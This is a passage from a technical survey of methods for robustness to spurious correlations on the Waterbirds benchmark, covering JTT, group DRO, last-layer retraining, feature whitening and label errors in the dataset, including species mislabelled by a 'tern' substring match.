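| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 33.9 points |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 24.2 points |

When JTT was tuned for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by more than its 14.1-point lead over ERM in the main comparison. On CelebA it fell by half, from 81.1% to 40.6%. Tuning for the average usually led to a weaker regularization penalty and longer training, which make reweighting less effective.

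Idrissi and colleagues found the same dependence in every method they tested. When they selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 19.7 for JTT and 14.9 for group DRO. Group DRO with labels only in training averaged 65.6%, while ERM with labels only in validation averaged 73.5%. A developer who can label only one of the two sets should probably label the validation set, which is smaller.

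*Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) reports a similar pattern on Waterbirds and a small version of CivilComments. Using group labels for validation raised worst-group accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 points, while the paper's proposed training method raised it by about 2 points over ERM.

JTT may not need many group labels for validation. Liu and colleagues tuned it on random subsets of the Waterbirds validation set. Worst-group test accuracy was 84.0% with a fifth of the pictures, 86.9% with a tenth (about 120 pictures) and 76.0% with a twentieth.

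The validation set is balanced, however, so those 120 pictures include about 13 waterbirds on land. A random sample of the same size with the training set's proportions would include one or two. To find 13, someone would have to label about 1,100 pictures, almost as many as in the full validation set. They would also have to know that backgrounds are the problem, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

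Some researchers have looked for ways to select a model without group labels. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) tunes both JTT and a related method by choosing the model whose accuracy differs least between the classes. This is reasonable for networks that favour the more common class, as ERM does on Waterbirds. But the rule can't detect a classifier that relies only on the background, because such a classifier would get half of each class right on the balanced validation set, making the difference zero.

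### Group information in other forms

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* that methods like JTT rely on group information in two ways, one of which is model selection. They list the 72.6% ERM score as a result without validation group labels, but Liu and colleagues had used those labels to choose it, so even this baseline understates how poorly ERM does without them.

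These methods also assume that the training set contains examples of every group. JTT, for example, can upweight waterbirds on land only if the training set includes some. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this assumption with photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, where the task was to name the object's shape. The training set included every shape and every colour but only some of the combinations, while the test set had all combinations in equal numbers. With half of the combinations in training, ERM scored 47.7%, JTT 48.9% and group DRO 46.0%, about what a network would get by classifying only the familiar combinations correctly. The standard Waterbirds benchmark can't reveal this weakness because all four groups appear in training.

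Their own method infers the shortcut from a deliberately simple model. They train a linear classifier on the features of a pretrained network and treat its answer $\hat{b}$ as a stand-in for the background. They then train the main network, whose output for class $y$ is $h_\theta(x)_y$, with an adjustment:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(h_\theta(x)_y + \eta \log \hat{p}(y \mid \hat{b})\bigr)$$

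Here $\hat{p}(y \mid \hat{b})$ estimates how common each class is among training pictures that get the answer $\hat{b}$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\hat{b}$ matched the background exactly, a picture with water would start with an 85% probability of "waterbird", the share of waterbirds among training pictures with water. Learning the background would then reduce the training loss only a little, so training would push the network more toward learning the bird. The network makes its test predictions without the adjustment.

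Tsirigotis and colleagues also use $\hat{b}$ in place of group labels in validation. They sort the validation pictures into four sets by true class and $\hat{b}$, then keep the network with the highest accuracy on its worst set. They report 86.1% worst-group accuracy and 91.5% average accuracy on Waterbirds, close to JTT's results with real group labels. On the robot arm photographs, their method scored 80.5% with half the combinations, which they attribute mainly to better pretraining.

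No method can find the shortcut from the training data alone in every case. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. For instance, the Waterbirds training set could equally well have come from someone who sorted pictures by background and got 5% of the labels wrong, in which case the birds would be the shortcut. JTT and similar methods resolve this ambiguity by assuming that a network learns the shortcut first. This is true of Waterbirds, but a developer with a new dataset would need some other reason to believe it.

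### Two methods from 2026

In June 2026, Garg and colleagues introduced neural classification trees, which use no group labels in training or validation. As in JTT, a first network trains briefly, here for one epoch. The pictures it classifies correctly form the "easy" part of each class, and those it misclassifies form the "hard" part. The network then learns to predict all four parts, and a picture receives the class of the highest-scoring part. The procedure can divide the parts again if this seems to help.

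The parts correspond fairly well to the real groups. The network assigned 82% of landbirds on water to the hard landbird part and 74% of waterbirds on land to the hard waterbird part. Garg and colleagues therefore also use the parts for model selection, by measuring accuracy separately on the validation pictures assigned to each. The lowest of these accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.87 with true worst-group accuracy during training. Their final networks reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy and 92.8% average accuracy on Waterbirds.

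This is 25 points above the 63.3% they list for ERM, which they took from earlier work. It is only 2.5 points above the ERM result of Idrissi and colleagues, but that result required validation group labels, and the tree's did not.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, took a different approach in October. They use no group labels in training but rely heavily on those in the validation set. Their method, POTER, starts with the 599 mismatched validation pictures as a reference set. It then uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. The points are the pictures' features from a pretrained network, and weight can move only between pictures of the same class. The calculation gives each training picture a number $f_i$, which measures how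 much the cost would rise if that picture had more weight. Pictures similar to the reference set have a low $f_i$, and POTER gives them more weight:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. After further rescaling, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where a weight of 1 means no change. One round of weighted training then gave 90.9% worst-group accuracy and 92.7% average accuracy.

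POTER's advantage over JTT is clearest when some training labels are wrong. Randomly flipping 10% of the Waterbirds training labels mislabels about 480 pictures, twice the number of mismatched ones. A network will misclassify many of these at first, so JTT adds them to its error set and trains on them repeatedly. In results that Jo and colleagues quote from earlier work, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% to 56.5% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 6.0% with 20%. POTER scored 89.4% and 87.9% at the same noise levels. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird usually looks unlike the waterbirds in the reference set, so POTER gives it little weight.

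Jo and colleagues also tried POTER without group labels. They used the whole validation set as the reference and selected by mean validation accuracy, and worst-group accuracy was still 89.3%. They say this result probably benefits from the balanced validation set. Half of its pictures are mismatched, so a network that relies on the background gets a low mean accuracy, and the mean can stand in for worst-group accuracy. The learning rate and penalty were also the ones Liu and colleagues had chosen for JTT using group labels. A developer whose validation set is as skewed as the training set would have neither advantage.

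The table lists the group labels that each method uses. Last-layer retraining, another popular approach, also uses group labels in validation. Every method in the table except default ERM used the balanced validation set to choose its settings or stopping point, even if it didn't use the group labels. The scores come from different papers with different hyperparameter searches, so small differences between rows mean little.

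| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, default settings | No | No | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| JTT, tuned for average | No | No | 62.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| Adjustment by a simple model | No | No | 86.1% | Tsirigotis and colleagues |
| Neural classification tree | No | No | 88.0% | Garg and colleagues |
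| POTER, without group labels | No | No | 89.3% | Jo and colleagues |
| CVaR DRO | No | Yes | 75.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| ERM, widely tuned | No | Yes | 85.5% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| JTT | No | Yes | 86.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| POTER | No | Yes | 90.9% | Jo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |

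## Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO, subsampling and JTT change how the whole network learns. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer of an ERM network, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. They concluded that the ERM network had already learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. Their experiments support this, although later results suggest that the network learned most of its bird features from ImageNet.

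### Deep feature reweighting

All the layers of a ResNet-50 except the last form its feature extractor, which turns a picture $x$ into a list $z(x)$ of 2,048 numbers, called features. With two classes, the last layer amounts to a single score, a weighted sum of the features:

$$s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

A positive score means "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird". Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting, or DFR. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

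1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels or early stopping.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the features of every validation picture.
3. Select 133 validation pictures from each of the four groups, or 532 in total.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these pictures.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random selections, ten times in all, and average the ten sets of weights.

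The fourth step is a logistic regression with a penalty. With $y_i = 1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This kind of penalty, known as an L1 penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero. It is useful here because 2,048 features are more than enough to fit 532 pictures by chance patterns. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was only 87.7%. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune.

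DFR's 92.9% is 1.5 points above the published score for group DRO, but the difference is only about one standard error, so the two methods are effectively tied. However, DFR needs no group labels for the 4,795 training pictures, and fitting the last layer takes very little computation. DFR's accuracy also depends little on how the first network was trained. One ERM network with a stronger weight penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and a new last layer raised it to 88.0%.

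Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On data with the same group proportions as the training set, the retrained network makes about three times as many mistakes as the original.

### Birds without backgrounds

To find out what ERM networks learn about birds, Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures had matching backgrounds, and another in which every bird was on plain grey. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each version, then tested it on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on birds against grey.

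| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the standard 95% pairing, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points. The network trained on images with 100% matching backgrounds could have classified all of them by background alone, but it still recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on birds on grey.

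The two cues also seem to work almost independently. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the bird and the scenery of each test picture through the network separately, and found that the scores roughly added up to the score for the whole picture:

$$s(\text{bird on scene}) \approx s(\text{bird}) + s(\text{scene})$$

Suppose a gull contributes $+2$ and a forest $-3$. The total is $-1$, so the network predicts "landbird" even though its features detect the gull. A new last layer that shrinks the forest's contribution to $-0.5$ would correct the mistake without changing the features.

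The last row of the table is for a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds. It can't have learned a link between background and class from those pictures, but its worst-group accuracy on ordinary pictures was still only 75.2%, perhaps because the unfamiliar scenery disrupted its predictions. A score of about 75% is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the spurious correlation.

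On pictures without backgrounds, the ordinarily trained network in *ExMap* averaged only 44.2%, far below the scores here. The reason isn't clear, but differences in training or in what replaces the background may matter.

Kirichenko and colleagues then reversed the task, so that networks had to identify the background and the bird became the shortcut. When the bird matched the background in 95% of training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. When it matched in all of them, the figures were 36.1% and 92.7%. The bird interfered with recognising the background about as much as the background had interfered with recognising the bird. This is evidence against the usual explanation that networks rely on the background because it is easier to learn, at least for a pretrained ResNet-50.

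### The advantage of training on validation pictures

DFR fits its last layer to validation pictures, which group DRO and JTT use only to choose settings. The validation set has 599 mismatched pictures, compared with 240 in the training set. Each of DFR's ten fits uses all 133 of the validation set's waterbirds on land, more than twice the number in the training set. Together, the ten random selections should include about 450 of the validation set's 466 landbirds on water.

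Kirichenko and colleagues ran several other versions that help to separate the effect of these extra pictures from that of the method:

| Part trained in the final step | Pictures used in the final step | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of an ERM network | Balanced validation pictures | 92.9% |
| Last layer of an ERM network | Balanced training pictures | 90.2% |
| Last layer of an ERM network that saw no mismatched pictures | Balanced training pictures | 89.9% |
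| Last layer of an ImageNet network | Balanced validation pictures | 88.7% |
| Whole ImageNet network | Balanced validation pictures | 89.3% |

The version of DFR that fits the last layer of an ordinary ERM network to balanced training images is the fairest to compare with group DRO. Its worst-group accuracy of 90.2% is slightly below group DRO's 91.4% and slightly above the 89.1% that Idrissi and colleagues got by subsampling, but neither difference is large enough to show which method is better. DFR's small lead over group DRO therefore seems to depend on the additional images.

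Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled pictures should train on them instead of using them only for tuning. This is reasonable advice for a developer, but when methods are ranked, training on these pictures gives DFR an advantage that might also help group DRO.

An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 89.3% when the whole network was trained on the balanced validation pictures alone. The 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures therefore account for only about 3.6 points of DFR's score.

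Validation pictures also have the advantage of being new to the network. During ERM training, the network may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land, which changes their features. A last layer fitted to those features then has to classify test birds whose features differ. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features and found such a shift between the mismatched training and test pictures. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) likewise concludes that the highest worst-group accuracy requires retraining the last layer on pictures that are new to the network.

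That paper called last-layer retraining a "free lunch" because it could help even if the held-out set was as skewed as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training pictures in a class converge towards a single point. Under this explanation, that point would lie close to the majority group, and held-out pictures would avoid the problem because their features don't collapse. But the networks showed no sign of neural collapse within the usual training time.

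The evidence instead pointed to group balance. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but it helped greatly when the balance was better. Hill and colleagues also examined retraining methods that don't require group labels, such as balancing the classes or giving more weight to pictures that are hard for the ERM network to classify. They attribute most of the gains from these methods to indirectly improving group balance.

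They note that Waterbirds is the only one of their four datasets whose held-out pictures are distributed differently from the training pictures. If a developer set aside 1,199 random pictures with the training proportions, about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and a balanced set would contain about 56 pictures instead of 532.

### Pretraining and architecture

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from scratch. ERM gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and DFR raised it to only 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 62.6%. The network's features evidently contained little information about birds, which limited how well a new last layer could classify them. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set.

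Other datasets better support the claim that ERM learns core features despite a shortcut. On CelebA, which has far more training pictures, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.0% without pretraining and 88.3% with it. In another experiment, a small network was trained to classify handwritten digits whose colour matched their class in 99.5% of the training pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 0% with ERM, but retraining the last layer raised it to 80.4%.

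Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied the role of pretraining more systematically. They used DFR to test the features, since a last layer fitted to balanced pictures can identify the birds only if the features contain the necessary information. The table combines their results with the from-scratch score above. ImageNet-22k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, and ConvNeXt is a newer type of network.

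| Network | Pretraining | Before training on Waterbirds | After training on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | – | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | – | 97.2% |

All these scores are worst-group accuracies, measured after fitting the last layer to balanced validation images. Training the ConvNeXt network's features on Waterbirds added only 0.3 points. Izmailov and colleagues say its high score before that training is unsurprising, because ImageNet-22k includes many of the same kinds of birds as classes. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

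Pretraining helps even without retraining the last layer. The ConvNeXt network with the highest score in the table reached 88.9% after ordinary training (ERM) alone, more than many specialised methods achieve with a ResNet-50. A paper that combines a new training method with a newer network therefore needs an ERM baseline on the same network.

The type of network seems to matter less than its general quality. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, including vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and convolutional networks such as ResNet. Models with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after DFR, regardless of type. Without DFR, the relationship was less regular, and many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% whatever their average.

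### What group DRO changes

Izmailov and colleagues used the same approach to test whether group DRO learns better features than ERM or only a better last layer. Before DFR, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. After DFR, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. Retraining the last layer eliminated ERM's disadvantage but did not improve group DRO, so group DRO's success seems to come mainly from how it weights the features.

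On its own, this comparison is weak evidence about feature learning. With a ResNet-50, ImageNet features score 88.2% before any training on Waterbirds, which leaves little room to detect differences between the features that training methods produce. But Izmailov and colleagues found similar results on other datasets where training improved the features more. After DFR, none of the specialised methods beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset.

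The results also help explain why group DRO needed regularisation in the original experiment. Izmailov and colleagues found that a weight penalty often improved ERM's worst-group accuracy before DFR, but networks trained without one did about as well after DFR. The results for early stopping were similar. Both measures seem to keep the last layer from relying too heavily on the background, but not to improve the features much.

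Some training choices did make the features worse. Random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle in each training picture, lowered worst-group accuracy after DFR. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that erasing encourages the network to learn the background, because a rectangle can easily hide the whole bird but rarely all of the background.

### What retraining leaves behind

High worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network ignores the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated DFR on Waterbirds and reported the accuracy for each group:

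| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

A mismatched background lowered the ERM network's accuracy by 13.1 points on landbirds and 23.7 on waterbirds. After DFR, the drops were 4.2 and 2.5 points. The background still seems to affect some predictions, though far fewer than before.

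Le and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 92.6% after DFR because they define the worst group as the one on which ERM did worst. By the usual definition, the figure is 91.3%, since landbirds on water have the lowest accuracy after DFR. The paper also reports that average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%, but this average weights every test picture equally. When each group is weighted by its share of the training set, average accuracy falls from 98.1% to 95.3%.

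Le and colleagues also found that, on average, 65% of the last-layer weights were zero after retraining on Waterbirds, which they interpret as DFR removing irrelevant features. But the L1 penalty produces zeros by design, so this number alone doesn't show how many of the removed features represented backgrounds.

Their evidence about individual features comes from photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear beside many benign lesions but no malignant ones. They added patches to pictures of malignant lesions to fill the missing group, then mapped the image regions that activated each feature. Some features responded only to the patch or other irrelevant areas, and some only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion unless there was a patch, in which case they responded to the patch instead. DFR kept some of these mixed features.

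A linear last layer can sometimes separate the signals in a mixed feature. If one feature measures bird plus background and another measures only background, subtracting the second from the first leaves the bird. This doesn't work for a feature that stops responding to the lesion when a patch appears, because that feature then contains no information about the lesion. The near-additive scores on Waterbirds suggest that this is less of a problem there.

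Le and colleagues caution that their findings on skin images may not apply to other datasets, and that the maps may be inaccurate. Their results suggest that a model can score well with DFR and still rely partly on the shortcut, but they don't show how often mixed features cause mistakes on Waterbirds.

### Whitening the features

DFR retrains the last layer on group-balanced pictures. In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues tried to correct the last layer without group labels by transforming the features first. They studied linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to an existing network's features, much like a new last layer.

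Their argument starts from the maximum-margin classifier and its preference for small weights. Some directions in the space of features vary much more between pictures than others. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along direction $k$, and $v_k$ the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The squared size of the original weights is then

$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

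A direction with a variance of 25 therefore needs only one twenty-fifth of the squared weight that a direction with a variance of 1 needs to have the same effect on the output. If the background causes more variation in the features than the bird does, a classifier can use the background with smaller weights. An ordinary L2 penalty also favors high-variance directions.

Whitening removes this preference. It centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales every direction to a variance of 1, so the quantity to minimise becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$. Standardisation is not enough because it rescales each feature separately and leaves the correlations in place.

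Holstege and colleagues tested this on a fine-tuned ResNet-50, fitting the probe to the skewed Waterbirds training set with equal weight for the two classes. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over untransformed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. The whitened probe also relied much less on high-variance directions, as the theory predicts. They tuned the probe on their skewed validation set, so the improvement doesn't depend on the balanced validation images that help many other methods on Waterbirds.

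They also proved a result for simulated data similar to that of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ in the bird and background measurements. If $\rho$ is the correlation between class and background, the contributions of bird and background to the whitened classifier's score approach

$$\text{bird: } \frac{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}{(1 + \sigma^2)^2 - \rho^2} \qquad\qquad \text{background: } \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1 + \sigma^2)^2 - \rho^2}$$

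When the background matches the bird in 90% of examples, $\rho$ is 0.8. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the bird contributes about 0.97 and the background 0.02, no matter how large the background feature was before whitening. If $\sigma$ is 1, the contributions are about 0.40 and 0.24, so the classifier still relies heavily on the background. Whitening removes the advantage of a cue that varies more, but the background still helps predict the label when the bird feature is noisy. The theorem also doesn't cover the case in the earlier theory of large models, where the background was measured more precisely than the bird.

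Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds. These scores aren't comparable with the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported, because Holstege and colleagues drew the balanced pictures from their skewed validation set and used an L2 penalty instead of L1. On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference to an ordinary probe. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not correspond to high-variance directions, and that a classifier may need these words to judge how two sentences are related.

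## Errors in the labels and images

Every score so far counts an answer as correct if it matches the dataset's label, but some of the labels are wrong. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) report that while testing a new training method on Waterbirds, they found that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird" and some of the background photographs already had birds in them.

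### What the audit found and corrected

The backgrounds are scenery photographs from Places that nobody had checked for wildlife, so a landbird can be pasted onto a lake that already has ducks on it. The correct label is "landbird", and a network that answers "waterbird" is marked wrong even though it may have recognised a real waterbird. A reader will probably attribute the error to the water background. This fault probably affects landbirds on water the most, since oceans and lakes presumably have more visible birds than dense forest. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed such pictures by hand.

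They say the wrong labels came from similar species names, and they corrected these labels too. They released the corrected dataset and trained a ResNet-50 on it with ERM, group DRO and their own method, MaskTune. MaskTune uses no group labels. It starts with a fully trained ERM network and finds the parts of each training picture that most influenced the network's prediction. It then blanks out those parts and trains the network for one more epoch, so that the network has to use other cues.

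| Method, corrected data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.0 ± 0.2% | 80.8 ± 1.3% |
| MaskTune | 93.0 ± 0.7% | 86.4 ± 1.9% |
| Group DRO | 94.4 ± 0.7% | 89.3 ± 3.1% |

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues write that ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 60% in the original experiment to 80.8% after they fixed the two faults. The fixes may not account for the whole rise, because different research teams trained the two networks in separate runs. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM on the uncorrected data just by searching more widely for good settings. Group DRO's score on the corrected data is also slightly lower than the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original, which is hard to explain if the corrections made the task much easier.

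A rough calculation suggests that relabelling the test pictures can explain only a small part of the rise. An accuracy of 60% on the 642 test waterbirds on land means about 385 correct answers. By the estimate below, about 45 of the 642 are really landbirds. Even if the network called all 45 landbirds and was marked wrong each time, removing them would raise its accuracy only to 385/597, or 64.5%. Reaching 80.8% this way would require removing about 165 pictures, a quarter of the group, all of them ones the network got wrong. The rest of the rise must come from differences in training. Cleaner training pictures may have helped, but measuring how much would require an ERM run with the same settings on the uncorrected data.

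### Three landbirds with "tern" in their names

A class list from October 2026 shows which species are affected. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, print a habitat label for each of the 200 CUB species. Three songbirds have the label "water", although close relatives of each have the label "land":

| Species | Label | Close relative | Label |
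|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Towhee | Water | Green-tailed Towhee | Land |
| Western Meadowlark | Water | Bobolink | Land |
| Western Wood Pewee | Water | Olive-sided Flycatcher | Land |

The dataset wrongly labels three species, a meadowlark, a towhee and a pewee, as waterbirds. Meadowlarks live in grassland, towhees in scrub and pewees in open woodland. The error occurs because the dataset's script searches species names for "tern", a type of seabird, and matches those letters in "Eastern" and "Western". "Northern" doesn't contain them, and the Northern Flicker and Northern Waterthrush are labeled as landbirds.

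*Peel, Don't Whack* names only the meadowlark and the pewee as examples of this error, but its counts imply that the towhee is affected too. A whole-word search yields 43 waterbird species with 2,483 photographs, 180 fewer than the 2,663 in the standard dataset. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the difference is about what three species would add, and too large for two.

The error is easy to miss because papers describe the labeling rule rather than the resulting labels. Liu and colleagues and *ExMap* both repeat the published list of seabirds and waterfowl, which would make all three species landbirds. Regenerating the dataset with the script from Sagawa and colleagues gives each species the same label as before, so it doesn't reveal the error either.

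*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) listed the three species as seabirds a year before the audit. It used Waterbirds to make a smaller task, in which a network had to tell 36 species of seabird from 36 species of landbird. The seabirds include the meadowlark, the pewee and the Eastern Towhee, while the landbirds include the Green-tailed Towhee, so the networks were trained to put the two towhees in opposite classes.

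The consequences may be worse for Wang and colleagues' work on knowledge editing, which means changing a trained model's answer to a particular question. They showed CUB photographs to models that can answer questions about pictures, asked whether each bird was a land or water bird, and kept photographs that the models got wrong. Each edit then taught a model the "correct" answer. A model that rightly calls a meadowlark a land bird counts as wrong under these labels, so the procedure tends to select mislabelled photographs and teach the model the error. Of the 208 test edits with "water" as the target answer, 190 use a photograph with no visible water. Many of these probably show real waterbirds that the models misjudged because of the scenery, but meadowlarks and towhees would be in the same group. The share of bad edits is unknown without a count of edits per species.

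### How many pictures are affected

The three species have about 60 photographs each, and CUB's official split puts about half of each species in the test set. Roughly 90 of the 1,284 test waterbird pictures, or 7%, are therefore mislabelled. The other estimates below assume that validation pictures were randomly chosen and backgrounds were assigned in the same way for these species as for any others.

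| Set | Pictures labelled "waterbird" | Mislabelled | Mislabelled, on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,113 | about 72 | about 4 |
| Validation | 266 | about 18 | about 9 |
| Test | 1,284 | about 90 | about 45 |

Four pictures matter because there are only 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, and many methods give these pictures a lot of extra weight. JTT, for example, is likely to train on 100 copies of a picture of a meadowlark in a forest with the label "waterbird".

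The mislabelled pictures also favour the background as a cue. The script labelled each bird before choosing a background, so about 95% of the mislabelled training birds have water behind them. In these pictures the background matches the label, while the bird's real habitat does not. The same is true of half the mislabelled test pictures. If a meadowlark appears in front of a lake, a network that uses only the background is marked right for predicting "waterbird", while one that correctly identifies the meadowlark as a landbird is marked wrong. If the background is a forest, both networks predict "landbird" and are marked wrong, so the picture can't show which cue a network relies on.

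### Why this is not a ceiling

A model can score above 93% on waterbirds even though 7% of the labels are wrong, because the errors are consistent. Every Western Meadowlark is labeled "waterbird" in both training and testing, so a network can learn to classify yellow-breasted birds with a black V on the chest as waterbirds, and the test counts those answers as correct. If the errors were random, nothing in a picture would indicate that its label was wrong, and no model could score above 93%.

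Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures in a waterbird group, and $w$ the fraction of the mislabelled ones that it calls "waterbird". If 7% of the group is mislabelled, its measured accuracy is

$$\text{measured accuracy} = 0.93\,a + 0.07\,w$$

Here are three invented models:

| Model | $a$ | $w$ | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every species | 100% | 0% | 93.0% |
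| Has learned the dataset's labels, with some mistakes | 95% | 95% | 95.0% |
| Knows birds equally well, but by their real habitat | 95% | 5% | 88.7% |

The model that classifies every bird correctly scores two points lower than one that misclassifies 5% of the real waterbirds. The last two models recognise birds equally well, but their scores differ by more than six points. Differences of this size exceed many of the reported gains from new methods.

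Some networks have passed 93% worst-group accuracy. The best ConvNeXt network that Izmailov and colleagues tested reached 97.2%, so it disagreed with the labels on at most 18 of the 642 pictures labelled as waterbirds on land. If about 45 of those labels are wrong, the network must have classified at least 27 of the mislabelled birds as waterbirds. It had evidently learned at least some of the wrong labels, either while training on Waterbirds or when its last layer was fitted to validation pictures.

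The wrong labels put zero-shot models at a particular disadvantage, because those models were not trained on them. The errors therefore affect comparisons between models trained on the same Waterbirds images less than comparisons between these models and ones trained on other data.

### Kingfishers and other debatable labels

Some labels look wrong but follow the published rule. CUB has five species of kingfisher, and Waterbirds labels them all as landbirds because the rule's lists of seabirds and waterfowl don't include them. Many birdwatchers would disagree. All About Birds' *Birds by the Water*, part of an online course, includes the Belted Kingfisher among the birds that feed at the water's edge and explains that kingfishers dive from perches to catch fish. But the White-breasted Kingfisher often hunts in fields and woods far from any water, so labeling all five species as waterbirds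 would also be questionable. The two waterthrushes are similarly hard to classify because they are warblers by descent but spend much of their time walking along streams.

I would not call these errors in the dataset. "Waterbird" is an everyday word with no exact definition, so neither label is simply true, but a two-class task still has to put each bird in one class.

Unlike the kingfishers' labels, the meadowlark's label contradicts the dataset's own rule, so correcting it restores the task that Sagawa and colleagues described. Relabeling the kingfishers would define a new task.

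The test set has about 150 pictures of kingfishers and about 90 of the three mislabelled songbird species. Kingfishers make up only about 3% of the much larger landbird groups, so a model that calls every kingfisher a waterbird loses about three points of accuracy on landbirds. A model that calls these songbirds landbirds loses about seven points on waterbirds. These losses don't add up in worst-group accuracy, because they fall on different groups and the measure depends only on the lowest one.

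### Backgrounds with both land and water

Group labels can be doubtful too. A photograph from the lake category may show a wooded shore, and a landbird pasted onto it counts as a landbird on water even if most of the visible scenery is trees. A network that relies on scenery may classify this bird correctly because of the trees, which would make it look slightly more robust than it is.

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, designed a version of group DRO for such cases. Their method, PG-DRO, lets a picture belong partly to one group and partly to another:

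1. Train a classifier to recognise the background, using the validation pictures and their group labels.
2. Use it to estimate, for each training picture, the probability that the background is land or water.
3. Combine these probabilities with the known bird class to get $\pi_{ig}$, the probability that picture $i$ belongs to group $g$.
4. Train the main network with group DRO, but divide each picture's loss among the groups according to these probabilities.

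If the classifier gives the wooded lake a 70% probability of being water, then 70% of the landbird's loss counts towards landbirds on water and 30% towards landbirds on land. The objective is

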